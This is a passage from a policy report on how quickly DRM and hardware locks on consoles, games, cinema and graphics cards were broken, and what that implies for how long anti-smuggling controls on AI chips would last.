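| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | Oct 2026 (partial) | None by Nov 2026 | More than 17 | Firmware 23.0.1 | Comptoir du Hardware; Doolan |

All 15 systems have been publicly broken at least once, and the median time to the first break is 25 months. Only 12 have definitely had a usable bypass. The Xbox One may be a thirteenth, depending on how easily other people can repeat Gaasedelen's attack. The Xbox Series row stops in August 2024 only because the table's last account of the console's security dates from then.

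### What the dates leave out

The date a flaw is made public is only the latest date it could have been discovered. When fail0verflow published its Switch attack, it said in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that several people had already found the same flaw independently. The group had been wary of publishing in case pirates used its work, and feared that a team selling piracy chips might act first. Hackers also save discoveries for later. Gezine, who works on PlayStation 5 jailbreaks, congratulated Hajhamid on the Switch 2 exploit but thought it "too early to burn the exploit", because publication lets Nintendo repair the flaw.

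Some breaks never become public. Pirate sites carry full-quality copies of streaming series, but the public tools for Widevine's lowest level give only low-quality video, so somebody probably has a better method and keeps it private. A state that had found a way into an AI chip would have even more reason to keep it secret. The delays in the table therefore probably overstate how long a capable attacker took to first succeed.

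Other omissions make DRM look weaker than it is. Unbroken consoles rarely make the news, so a list compiled from memory or headlines overrepresents failures. Professional systems seldom appear, because hobbyists don't own the equipment and journalists have nothing to report. Eleven of the 15 rows are consoles from three manufacturers, each of which learned from its own and the others' earlier failures, so the rows are not independent trials.

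Products still on sale that have not yet been broken create a different problem. The Switch 2 has lasted more than 17 months, but nobody knows how long it will last in total. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such products out would bias the result towards short delays, because only products that had already been broken would remain. Counting the Switch 2 as broken at 17 months would create the same bias.

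### The median with unbroken systems included

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use a survival curve, which shows the estimated share of cases that have lasted beyond any given time. The standard method, published by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier in 1958, uses each case for as long as it was under observation and then drops it. If *n* systems are still under observation just before a break and *d* of them fall at that moment, the surviving share is multiplied by

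1 − *d*/*n*

Applied to usable bypasses, with the approximate delays taken at the values in the table, the curve starts like this:

| Months since release | Still under observation | Broken then | Share surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 2 (Xbox, Xbox 360) | 87% |
| 14 | 13 | 1 (AACS) | 80% |
| 15 | 12 | 1 (Switch) | 73% |
| 30 | 10 | 1 (3DS) | 66% |
| 32 | 9 | 1 (PlayStation 5) | 59% |
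| 35 | 8 | 1 (CSS) | 51% |
| 45 | 7 | 1 (PlayStation 3) | 44% |

The number of systems under observation falls from 12 to 10 between the third and fourth rows. The original Switch drops out because it had been broken, and the Switch 2 because its record stops at 17 months. The Switch 2 counts as unbroken up to that point and does not affect the estimate afterwards.

The median, the time at which the surviving share first drops to half or below, is 45 months. Excluding the three systems that have no certain bypass would lower it to about 34 months. Whether the Xbox One counts as broken or unbroken at 148 months doesn't affect the median, because the surviving share drops below half long before then.

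The figure is rough because there are so few systems. Removing any one row leaves it at 35 or 45 months, and counting the PlayStation 5 from Relapse raises it to 50. The spread is more informative. A quarter of the systems were broken within 15 months, but it took about ten years for three quarters to be broken. A company planning a new control could not safely expect it to last six months, like the Xbox 360's, or 12 years, like the Xbox One's.

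Nor is the curve a forecast for AI chips, since nearly all the attackers behind it were hobbyists or small pirate businesses.

### Digital cinema

The scheme that protects films on their way to cinemas is the best candidate for one that was never broken. The Hollywood studios published its first specification in 2005. A cinema receives the film as an encrypted file and the decryption key in a separate message. That key works only on a particular server and only between set dates. The server stores its own private key in a module designed to erase it if somebody opens the case. The film also carries an invisible watermark that identifies the cinema and the time of the showing.

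No public tool lets a cinema strip the encryption from any film it receives, even though many people would like a perfect copy of a new release. Digital cinema has gone more than 20 years without a usable bypass as the table defines it, longer than any of the 15 systems. Adding it as a sixteenth system, still unbroken, would leave the median at 45 months.

It is still a weak counterexample. Cinema owners, unlike a teenager who owns a console, depend on the studios for their next film and would lose their business if a watermark led back to them. The servers are expensive, and few hobbyists can get one to experiment on. It is also easier for pirates to film the screen, or to wait a few weeks until the film reaches a streaming service with weaker protection. And the public record would look the same if somebody had quietly extracted the keys from a server.

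For chip controls, the comparison fits a large data-centre company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia much better than it fits a smuggler, because the company could lose its supplier and has an address that inspectors can visit.

The claim that every copy-protection scheme was eventually broken is therefore close to true for consumer products. Every system in the table has had at least a partial public break, and all those on sale for more than ten years have had a serious one. The claim is not proven for professional systems, and for the Switch 2 and the Xbox Series it was still a prediction when their records ended. But "eventually" can mean anything from six months to more than 12 years. An AI chip that a data centre replaces after five years would have outlasted the protection on most of these products, but not the Xbox One's.

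## Why some consoles held for years, and how the Xbox One fell

The Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month, and AMD supplied the main chip for both. Owners could play copied games on a PlayStation 4 after 50 months, while the Xbox One's protection lasted about three times as long. Microsoft may have built better security, or fewer people may have wanted to break it. A maker of AI chips could copy the security but could not make smugglers lose interest in the chips, so it matters how much each factor contributed.

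### The mistakes in the first Xbox

The security of Microsoft's first console, the original Xbox from 2001, lasted six months. Steil (2005) explains why in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. Microsoft had built the machine from ordinary PC parts. At startup the processor ran 512 bytes of secret code, which decrypted the next program and should have checked that nobody had altered it. The best place for this code was inside the processor, but Microsoft wanted to use cheap off-the-shelf processors, so it put the code in a neighbouring chip. As a result, the code and its key crossed the circuit board every time the console started.

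The developers thought that nobody could listen in on such a fast connection. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, built a device that could, and recovered the key. Other hackers then found that the check on the next program did nothing, because Microsoft had chosen a cipher unsuitable for the job. Soon there were modchips, small circuit boards that an owner solders into a console to get round its protection.

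### A console that trusts only its main chip

Tony Chen helped build the online service Xbox Live before moving to console security in 2011 and working on the Xbox One with Microsoft's hardware team and AMD, according to a short Microsoft biography, *Tony Chen*. He explained the console's design at a conference in Redmond in October 2019. The firmware company 3mdeb reported his reasoning in its notes on the event, *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019).

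Like other DRM, console security had to guard against the machine's owner, who could gain free games or an advantage in online play by breaking it. Console makers sell the machine at a loss and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business.

Chen's team worked out which parts of the machine such an owner could interfere with. The main chip's circuits had features of 28 nanometres, too small for anyone to alter at a reasonable cost, but an owner could replace anything outside the chip with a device that imitated it. The team therefore trusted only the main chip. It assumed that attackers could read and change anything on the flash memory, the hard disk, the game disc and even the main memory, and that they would try every pin on the chip.

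When the Xbox One loads a game, the main chip decrypts it, then encrypts it again with a different key before putting it in memory. Anyone who taps the connection between the chip and memory, as Huang did on the original 2001 Xbox, gets only scrambled data.

The console starts from permanent code in its boot ROM, which checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the game, in what engineers call a chain of trust. A dedicated security processor manages the early steps and records a fingerprint of each program. Each key is available only during the step that needs it, so a hacker who takes over the operating system can't read the keys that the boot ROM used. The security processor also prevents an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

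Microsoft could replace every link in the chain except the boot ROM. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of the talk in which Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack, notes that breaking one version did not let anyone decrypt or run the next. A flaw in the operating system, like the one Collateral Damage used in 2024, was therefore temporary. Because a flaw in the boot ROM would be permanent, Microsoft wrote that program from scratch and kept it to about 19 kilobytes of code.

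Chen wanted these defenses to make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. 3mdeb reports that Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that an owner who hoped to copy ten games would save nothing. Microsoft did not design the Xbox One to stop somebody who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip makers use to examine their own products, though the press later called the console unhackable. Chen knew that such people existed. By 3mdeb's account, he described a group that had bought several Xboxes, scraped away the chip layer by layer, planned where to drill and defeated security features.

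### The Bliss attack

Gaasedelen presented the attack, known as Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026, as Pure Xbox (2026) reported. The boot ROM's code had never leaked, so someone had to find out what it contained before anyone could attack it. According to mike_hearn, who summarized the talk for other programmers, this meant imaging the chip with a scanning electron microscope and turning the pictures into bits. The code had no known bugs.

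Gaasedelen therefore attacked the electronics that run the code. He used voltage glitching, which means briefly dropping the chip's supply voltage at the right moment so that it may skip or garble an instruction. Hackers had used a related method on the Xbox 360 in 2011, and Microsoft had prepared for such attacks. The boot ROM contains pauses of random length, so an attacker can't easily tell which instruction the chip has reached. Microsoft had also switched off the signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip's progress, and put parts of the startup process behind memory barriers so that one error would do little damage.

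Gaasedelen got past these defences by causing two errors in a single startup. One stopped the chip from setting up its memory barriers, and the other made it run instructions he had supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1 percent for each, so both succeed in roughly one startup in 10,000. If each startup took one second, an owner would wait nearly three hours on average for the console to come on. Reaching even that rate required millions of automated trial runs, and Gaasedelen had to develop his own tools to infer the chip's activity from faint electrical signals.

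Bliss gives the attacker control before the console has checked anything. The attacker can then run any operating system and decrypt the firmware and the games. No software update can fix the flaw, because it is in the silicon.

But the attack requires hardware work on each console, and Gaasedelen showed it only on the original 2013 model. Kotaku (2026) noted that it does not work on the later One S or One X. According to programmers who discussed the talk on Hacker News, Microsoft built glitching protection into the first chips but left it off because it had not finished debugging it. Microsoft turned the protection on in later production runs but could not protect the consoles it had already sold.

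Nobody appears to have released a modchip based on Bliss by autumn 2026. Semiconductor Engineering considers the attack far beyond most development teams, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. mike_hearn thinks somebody could build a modchip, but adds that Microsoft could still recognise a 2013 console online and treat it with suspicion.

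The cost of such an attack can fall sharply, as it did with the Xbox 360. The 2011 glitch used on that console also needed specialised hardware, with different settings for each revision, but firms turned it into a board that anyone could buy. Joshua Kennedy bought one in 2017 but gave up on installing it. Tom's Hardware reported that he finished the installation in 2026 with the help of a $4 microcontroller. If the same happens with Bliss, later breaks might cost less than Chen's $600, even though the first took years of expert work.

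### How many people wanted to break it

Many owners had little reason to attack the Xbox One. Most of its games also ran on PCs, often in better versions, and people could pirate them there. Owners who wanted to run their own programs could use Microsoft's developer mode. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) reports that parts of the Xbox community considered hacking unnecessary because this mode already ran emulators, which are programs that imitate older consoles. The PlayStation 4 also outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so a hacker looking for an audience would have chosen the PlayStation.

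The Xbox One's developer mode may have been as much a part of its security design as the boot ROM. In 2005 Steil pointed out that the first Xbox had used one lock against three groups: people who wanted a cheap Linux computer, people who wrote their own games and programs, and pirates. All three needed the same lock open, so they could work on it together. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so the Linux enthusiasts left that console alone, and Steil thought this had delayed its being hacked. A Hacker News commenter recalls a Microsoft developer saying in a talk that the Xbox One's developer mode was there to separate hobbyists from pirates.

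The mode was a poor substitute in some ways. Commenters in the same discussion complain that it gives programs less memory, requires a government ID and is unavailable on consoles that Microsoft has banned from its online service. It had once cost money, and it never ran pirated games.

Some hackers did make serious attempts on the Xbox One. Gaasedelen said in his talk that "some kind of iron curtain came down" on Xbox security in 2013. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) says the console had stayed unhacked despite researchers' efforts. One Hacker News commenter says the people who hacked the Xbox 360 badly wanted to hack its successor too and were "just outgunned". Another suspects that hackers who say they never cared about hacking it are making excuses.

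This testimony is weak evidence by itself. A hacker who failed would rather say he wasn't interested, and one who admires the attack has reason to make the target sound difficult. Nobody has published how many people tried to hack the Xbox One or how long they spent on it.

### Linux on the PlayStation 3

People who think hackers' motives matter most to how long a console holds favour the PlayStation 3 as their example. Sony let owners install Linux on it from its launch in 2006, and nobody could play copied games on it until August 2010. Some hackers say the Linux option protected the console and that Sony provoked the attacks by removing it.

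The dates usually cited only partly fit this story. Sony left Linux off the slimmer model it launched in September 2009, and pirates had a usable bypass 11 months later. But Sony didn't remove Linux from older consoles until April 2010, three months after the first public break. That break had started from Linux, so this removal was a response to it and can't have caused it.

A commenter on Hacker News has a different explanation, which does not depend on anyone losing interest. Linux on the PlayStation 3 ran under a hypervisor, which was the strongest part of the console. Because Linux was the easiest way in, hackers spent years trying to break the hypervisor from there. The software that ran games was much weaker, and when somebody finally attacked it through the USB port, the hypervisor did not stop them and kept decrypting games. On this account, Sony was lucky for years that its attackers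 were working on the wrong part of the machine, and that could have changed at any time.

The Linux option also cost Sony money, because Sony sold the console at a loss and laboratories bought it in bulk as a cheap computer without buying any games. The US Department of Defense built a supercomputer from 1,760 of the consoles in 2010. Sony therefore had a business reason to remove the option, regardless of how that affected security.

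### Separating the lock from the motive

Design and motive both affect how long a lock lasts, and a simple model shows how they combine. Suppose that breaking a design takes *W* person-years of skilled work, and that *n* people on average are working on it full time. If they can divide the work evenly, the design lasts

*T* = *W*/*n*

years. The designer determines most of *W*, while *n* depends on how many people want the result and what they will pay. The table applies this to two imaginary consoles that both survive for 12 years.

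| Work needed | People working on it | Time the console lasts | Time a laboratory with 20 people needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 person-years | 5 | 12 years | 3 years |
| 6 person-years | 0.5 | 12 years | Under 4 months |

Both would have the same public record, but only the first would be much of an obstacle to a government. Real work can't be divided so neatly, because a team may have to finish reading the boot code before it can plan the attack. The last column is therefore too favorable to the laboratory.

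Bliss gives some evidence about *W*. It required the chip's code, new tools, two errors in one startup and a very long search, and a Hacker News commenter who had followed the work says it took Gaasedelen years. That is strong evidence that the design was hard to break, because a keen amateur would have faced the same obstacles as a bored one. But voltage glitching is an old method, and attackers were using related tricks on satellite television cards in the 1990s. A well-paid team could probably have started on the Xbox One in 2014 and finished long before 2026.

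The best test would compare consoles that people have equal reason to hack but that are protected differently. The later Xbox One models come close to this, because they play the same games and have the same developer mode as the original but are better protected against glitching. If somebody adapts Bliss to them within a year or two, the extra protection added little. If they remain unbroken for much longer, it may have added a great deal, although people also have less reason to hack them now that anyone who wants an unlocked Xbox One can look for a 2013 model.

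In March 2026 a commenter on Hacker News proposed the Switch 2 as a test of whether hackers had lost interest in the Xbox One or couldn't break it. People want Nintendo's games and can't buy them for a PC. The Switch 2 also has a much stronger design than the original Switch, with processors that check each other for the kind of error a glitch causes. The commenter predicted that nobody would crack it before 2035, while another expected it to be cracked in about a year.

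The second forecast was close for the partial break of October 2026, although Walker (2026), in *The Switch 2 Has Been Jailbroken For The First Time*, called the methods convoluted. Pirates had a usable bypass for the original Switch after 15 months and still had none for the Switch 2 after 17. Demand for the two consoles is similar, so the new design is probably the main reason for the difference, but a two-month lead is too short to be conclusive. The use of OpenAI's Codex in the break shows that *n* no longer counts only people, although Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, points out that the result is not a one-click hack. If AI tools do more of the searching, a console that few people are trying to break may fall sooner than the Xbox One did.

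On the PlayStation 5, hackers' motives changed while the security stayed much the same. Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026) suggests that hackers stepped up their efforts after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Microsoft, which had a programme that let owners turn their discs into digital licences, drew less anger. *Grand Theft Auto VI* followed, an $80 game with no PC version that reportedly needs the latest PlayStation 5 firmware. Within weeks of that firmware's release, the hacker Gezine posted a video that seemed to show he had broken into its kernel.

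Strong demand for the game seems to have brought forward the attack on the kernel, but that attack was not enough to pirate the game. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) explains that pirates would also need a way through the hypervisor, the next layer of the design, and none had appeared.

The evidence therefore supports both explanations, probably in this order. The design made the Xbox One too hard for casual hackers and for the small firms that had made modchips for earlier consoles. Weak demand then kept away the larger, better-funded effort that could have succeeded years sooner. Researchers could tell how much each contributed from a log of the hours Microsoft's testers and outside hackers spent on the console. An AI chip's maker could measure the effort spent attacking it before the sale by paying a skilled team to try and publishing the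 team's size, budget and results.

### A chip that many people badly want

If the Xbox One held for 12 years mainly because of its design, an AI chip with similar protection could reasonably hold for several years, even against determined attackers. But if it held mainly because few people wanted to break it, its record is almost no evidence of how long a chip that smugglers and governments want would last. A cautious planner has to allow for the second possibility. In the model, 20 times as many attackers would shorten 12 years to about seven months.

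The $600 target does not carry over to AI chips either. Microsoft based it on what one owner could save on games. Someone who unlocks an AI chip gains the use of hardware worth many times more than a console, and may have thousands of identical chips. They can also afford the laboratory tools that Chen's team left out of its calculations. Microsoft's method is still useful, because it sets the cost of an attack above what the attacker would gain.

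Chip makers could also give legitimate users an approved way to get what they need, as the developer mode did. A university with a second-hand AI chip might want to get around its operating licence because the company that issued the licences has closed. A cloud company might want to switch off a location check that keeps raising false alarms. Neither is a smuggler, but either might publish a method that smugglers could use. A quick, reliable way to replace a licence or correct a false alarm would remove their reason to look for such a method. It would not stop buyers who want exactly what the control forbids from looking, just as the developer mode did not give pirates what they wanted.

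The Xbox One's lock stayed intact for years, but pirates could still get most of its games through the PC versions, so a long survival record doesn't show that a lock achieved its purpose. If smugglers bought chips without an operating licence, as Rohlf expects, the licence could also go unbroken for a decade while the export control achieved nothing.

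## Calculating what a delay is worth

A short-lived lock can also be worth using if what it protects loses most of its value early. The best evidence comes from PC games, because publishers earn much of a game's revenue in the first weeks after release. Hackers have broken the same protection system within days on some games and only after more than a year on others.

### What publishers gained from Denuvo

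That protection is Denuvo, a program that publishers build into their games to stop people from playing copies they haven't paid for. It first appeared in 2014. For most of its history, a hacker had to find and disable Denuvo's checks in each game separately. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*, this could take months.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what those months were worth to publishers by measuring how much less a game earned once a crack was available. According to heise online's *Games*, he studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on the PC game store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. A simple comparison would mislead if hackers went for the bestsellers first, so he checked whether price, user ratings or genre predicted a quick crack, and found that none did. TechSpot reports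 that this let him treat the timing of cracks as random.

Few publishers release sales figures, so Volckmann used new Steam user reviews and, for single-player games, average player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He estimated that a game earns about 19 percent less per week once a crack is out. The total loss therefore depends on how much of the game's revenue is still to come. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates for three dates. The last column below applies them to an imaginary game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it.

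| When the crack appears | Loss of total revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $10 million |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $2.5 million |
| 12 weeks after release | Near zero | Near zero |

For this publisher, the first six weeks of protection are worth about $7.5 million, the next six about $2.5 million, and any time after that almost nothing.

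Denuvo usually lasted through the first 12 weeks, after which a crack no longer cost the publisher much. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* reports that hackers had cracked a quarter of the games after about seven weeks, half after five months and three quarters after just over a year. More than half were therefore still protected at 12 weeks, although a list of broken schemes would count three quarters of them as failures. TechSpot puts the revenue that Denuvo protected at around 15 percent on average. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann as seeing "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", by which he meant more than three months.

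The estimates have several weaknesses. Reviews and player numbers are stand-ins for sales, and a crack might change how many people write reviews as well as how many buy the game. If hackers cracked a quarter of the 86 games within seven weeks, the figures for early cracks come from only about 20 games. Volckmann compared only games with Denuvo, so he couldn't measure how many customers refused to buy a game because of it. The estimates also leave out Denuvo's fee, which a publisher would have to subtract from the revenue saved.

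### Denuvo's record up to late 2026

Early in 2026, hackers found a general way around Denuvo. They left its checks in place and ran a hypervisor underneath Windows that gave the checks false answers, so the game started as if nobody had tampered with it. TorrentFreak reports that a pirated copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within hours of its release, and that pirated copies of other big titles appeared on their first day. By 29 April, practically every single-player game with Denuvo was said to have been cracked (Fontana, *Denuvo cracked*, 2026). Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, mentions only a small group of virtual-reality games as exceptions.

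The method was close to a class break. Hackers still had to prepare a version for each game, but that now took hours instead of weeks or months. People who used the method had to switch off important security features in Windows and often had trouble on computers with Intel processors.

By Volckmann's estimates, a crack costs a publisher much more when the game is new. *Assassin's Creed Shadows* had been on sale for about a year when the new method defeated its protection, so its publisher would have lost almost nothing. *Resident Evil Requiem* had no protected weeks, which would cost its publisher about 20 percent of the game's PC revenue.

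Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised a technical fix, and Denuvo also sued voices38, an anonymous hacker who was still cracking games in the old way and released five cracks on a single day in September. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the lawsuit covers 26 games. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group behind the hypervisor method broke up two weeks after Denuvo sued, and that a member cited legal action as a concern. But court orders to Discord, Reddit and the owner of Steam did not reveal who voices38 was, and Denuvo has asked for 90 more days to find out, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*.

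The technical fix gained some time. In October an updated Denuvo in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* withstood the usual bypass, but hackers had an improved one by the end of the month. Reports of a full crack followed in November, according to GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11*. That month voices38 also cracked *Phantom Blade Zero*, less than a month after its release, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. Microsoft may help Denuvo further in 2027, when it plans to let programs check through Windows whether a computer's security features are on. A game could then refuse to run on a computer set up for the hypervisor method, but Denuvo has not said it will use the feature.

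Within a year, the delay from Denuvo fell from months to hours, then recovered to a few weeks for at least some games. A few weeks are still worth paying for, because most of the benefit comes in the first six weeks. But a publisher that had planned its 2026 releases around Denuvo's average survival time would have badly overestimated how long they would stay protected.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

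A 2021 control on graphics cards resembles the AI proposals more closely, because it restricted what an owner could do with a chip. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has offered $2 million to $10 million for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, cites it as a precedent. People were buying Nvidia's cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, earning the currency by doing calculations that secured its network, and Nvidia wanted to keep cards available for gamers.

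The first card with the limiter, the RTX 3060, went on sale in February 2021. Its driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, while games ran normally. Nvidia said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so that nobody could simply remove the limit.

Within three weeks, Nvidia published a test driver for developers that accidentally removed the mining limit on the RTX 3060 in some set-ups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. In May 2021 the company began selling a revised RTX 3060 that did not work with the faulty driver, and it extended the limiter to most of its other new cards.

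Outsiders took longer to get around the limit. In August 2021 the makers of a mining program called NBMiner got the limited cards to about 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that runs a market for mining power, released software that restored full speed on nearly all of them. Four months later, on 15 September 2022, Ethereum changed how it secured its network, which ended Ethereum mining.

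A miner who bought a limited card at the start of June 2021 would have run it at half speed for two and a half months, at 70 percent for almost nine months and at full speed for the last four. Over the whole period, the card would have done about three quarters as much mining as an unlimited one. The share of income lost was probably somewhat larger than a quarter, because Ethereum was worth much more in late 2021 than in the summer of 2022.

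The full bypass came too late to be of much use, so the limiter did fairly well judged by delay. Whether it served its purpose is much less clear. Graphics cards sold for well above their list prices throughout 2021. They became cheaper in the first half of 2022 as the price of Ethereum fell, just as the limiter was losing its last effect. Miners could also buy older Nvidia cards or AMD cards, neither of which had a limiter. The shortage might have been worse without the limiter, but nobody can say by how much.

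Longview thinks controls on AI chips need only make tampering less attractive than the alternatives. But even a weak control can meet that standard if buyers can get an unrestricted card from another maker.

### A formula for AI chips

An AI chip keeps its value longer than a new game and has no fixed date at which it becomes useless. But it loses value as better chips appear, so a delay early in its life is worth more than an equal delay later.

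Suppose that the value of using a chip halves every *h* years and that its owner retires it after *L* years. A control stops all unauthorised use for *T* years after delivery and then fails completely. At age *t*, the chip's use is worth 2^(−*t*/*h*) times what it was worth on the first day. Adding this up over the first *T* years gives a total proportional to 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*), and adding it up over the chip's whole life gives one proportional to 1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*). The share of the chip's lifetime value that the control denies is therefore

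(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / (1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*))

With *h* = 1 and *L* = 5, a control that lasts six months denies about 30 percent of the chip's lifetime value (0.293/0.969). One that lasts two years denies about 77 percent (0.750/0.969), even though the owner can use the chip freely for three of its five years.

These inputs are only illustrative. The accounts of large cloud companies give a range for *L*. Since 2025 Amazon has spread the cost of some of its servers over five years and Meta over five and a half, while Alphabet and Microsoft have used six.

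The right *h* depends on what the chip is for. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years for chips used in machine learning. If a chip's value depends on what the same computing power would cost in newer chips, *h* is about two years. But Epoch AI has also found that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. For buyers who want to keep up with the leading AI companies, the share of their computing needs that a chip meets halves about every six months. A buyer who can't get newer chips and wants to run existing models may find old ones almost as useful in their third year as in their first.

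The table covers this range for a chip with a five-year life.

| Value halves every | Control lasts 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 year | 30% | 52% | 77% | 90% |
| 2 years | 19% | 36% | 61% | 79% |
| No decline | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The chip's lifespan matters less than the rate of decline. With *h* = 2, extending the lifespan from five years to six lowers the two-year figure only from 61 to 57 percent.

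A six-month delay could therefore be worth half of a chip's value or a tenth of it. A government that wants to keep a rival from training the most advanced models can accept a shorter-lived control than a government that wants to stop criminals from running existing models. If both used the same chip control, a bypass that was only a nuisance to the first government could be a disaster for the second.

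If a control only slows the chip, as Nvidia's limiter did, the result has to be multiplied by the share of the speed that the control removes. Halving the speed for two years denies about 39 percent of the value when *h* = 1, compared with 77 percent for stopping the chip completely.

### When one break frees every chip

The formula counts *T* from the day a chip is delivered, but a class break unlocks every chip of a design on the same day. A control that lasts two years therefore denies two years of use only on the first chips sold.

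A hypothetical chip goes on sale in January 2027, and a class break becomes available in January 2029. The value of using the chip halves every year, and the chip lasts five years.

| Chip delivered | Time denied | Share of lifetime value denied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 2 years | 77% |
| January 2028 | 1 year | 52% |
| July 2028 | 6 months | 30% |
| December 2028 | 1 month | 6% |

If smugglers obtain the chips at a steady rate over the two years, the control denies 47 percent of the chips' value on average. The average is lower if supply grows, as it usually does for a new chip. With 1,000 chips in the first half-year, 2,000 in the second, 3,000 in the third and 4,000 in the fourth, it falls to about 38 percent. Someone told only that the control "lasted two years" would expect twice as much. Unless the maker can repair the flaw, the control denies nothing on chips of the same design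 delivered after those two years.

Nvidia's limiter failed this way when NiceHash's software unlocked cards that miners had bought a year earlier as well as new ones, but mining had only four months left. The general bypass for Denuvo opened many old games that had already earned most of their money. But an AI chip delivered a month before a class break would still have almost its whole working life ahead.

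Averages also don't show how much computing power becomes available at once. In the example with growing supplies, the smugglers have 10,000 working chips on the day of the break. If these were H100s, the smugglers could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. For a treaty meant to prevent such a run, the control would have provided a delay of little more than two years, however much value it had denied before the break.

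### Why a buyer may stockpile

A buyer who expects a class break has a reason to collect locked chips before it happens. Suppose that a locked chip costs $30,000, and that a new, unlocked one would be worth $60,000 to a smuggler over the five years before it becomes obsolete. If the value of using the chip halves every year, one that he stores for six months and then unlocks is still worth about $42,000 to him, but after a full year it is worth only about $29,000. Ignoring interest and storage, he makes a profit if the break comes within about 11 months. If the value of using the chip halves only every two years, he makes a profit if the break comes within about 18 months.

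The buyer is unlikely to be sure that a break is coming. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance of one after six months, and expects the chip to be worthless to him otherwise, the chip is worth $21,000 to him on average and he shouldn't buy it. A maker can therefore discourage stockpiling by giving buyers good reason to doubt that a break is coming, for example by publishing test results.

But the smuggler may not have to leave the chips idle. A shell company like the one in CNAS's Malaysian case could install them in a permitted country, obtain valid licences and rent them to ordinary customers. The rent would cover part or all of the purchase price while he waited. Once the lock could be broken, he would ship the chips to the country where they are forbidden. Until then he would not have broken any lock, and his purchases would look like those of any other data-centre company.

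A state that finds a flaw by itself is in an even better position, because it knows the break will work. If it uses the flaw on a few chips at a time and keeps quiet, the maker will go on selling the vulnerable design. It could also wait until it had enough chips for a large training run and unlock them all at once.

Exporters can limit the damage in advance by restricting how many chips a new customer may buy, so that a break frees fewer of them. Makers can also change the control's design between production runs, so that a method that breaks one run may not work on the others. After Nvidia revised the RTX 3060, the faulty driver still unlocked the first cards but not the revised ones. NiceHash's software later unlocked both.

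## Calculating what a bypass costs per chip

NiceHash's software could restore full speed to any number of graphics cards, but a miner who wanted twice the computing power still had to buy twice as many cards. A chip smuggler faces the same limit, so he has to consider the cost of getting each additional chip working. Depending on the bypass, that cost may be thousands of dollars or almost nothing.

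### Films can be copied and chips cannot

One of the clearest accounts of why DRM fails is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other researchers at Microsoft, which itself sold DRM. The paper examines the networks through which people illegally share films, songs and programs. It makes three assumptions: some customers will always get a widely sold film in a form they can copy, people will copy it if they can and want to, and fast connections link them. A single leak can therefore supply everyone. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology blog, called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model.

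On this account, the strength of the lock matters less than how fast copies spread. Even weak DRM would work very well if people could share only within small, isolated groups of friends, because somebody in each group would have to break it again. Sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. Biddle and colleagues used this to explain why the attack on the DVD came when it did, soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made it practical to swap films. Anderson's explanation is that Linux users had no approved player, but both explanations attribute the attack to a change in demand rather than a change in the lock.

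Nobody can share a chip the way people share a file once its DRM is broken. A chip's owner can rent it out over the internet, but an hour of computing used by one customer is unavailable to everyone else.

The method of freeing a chip, unlike the chip itself, may be just a file. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that people share hacks as easily as films, and that the code for copying DVDs spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. They called a DRM system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if someone who had broken one player could use what they had learned on the others. This is the same idea as a class break. AI chips can still have this weakness, although they escape the "infringe anywhere" problem.

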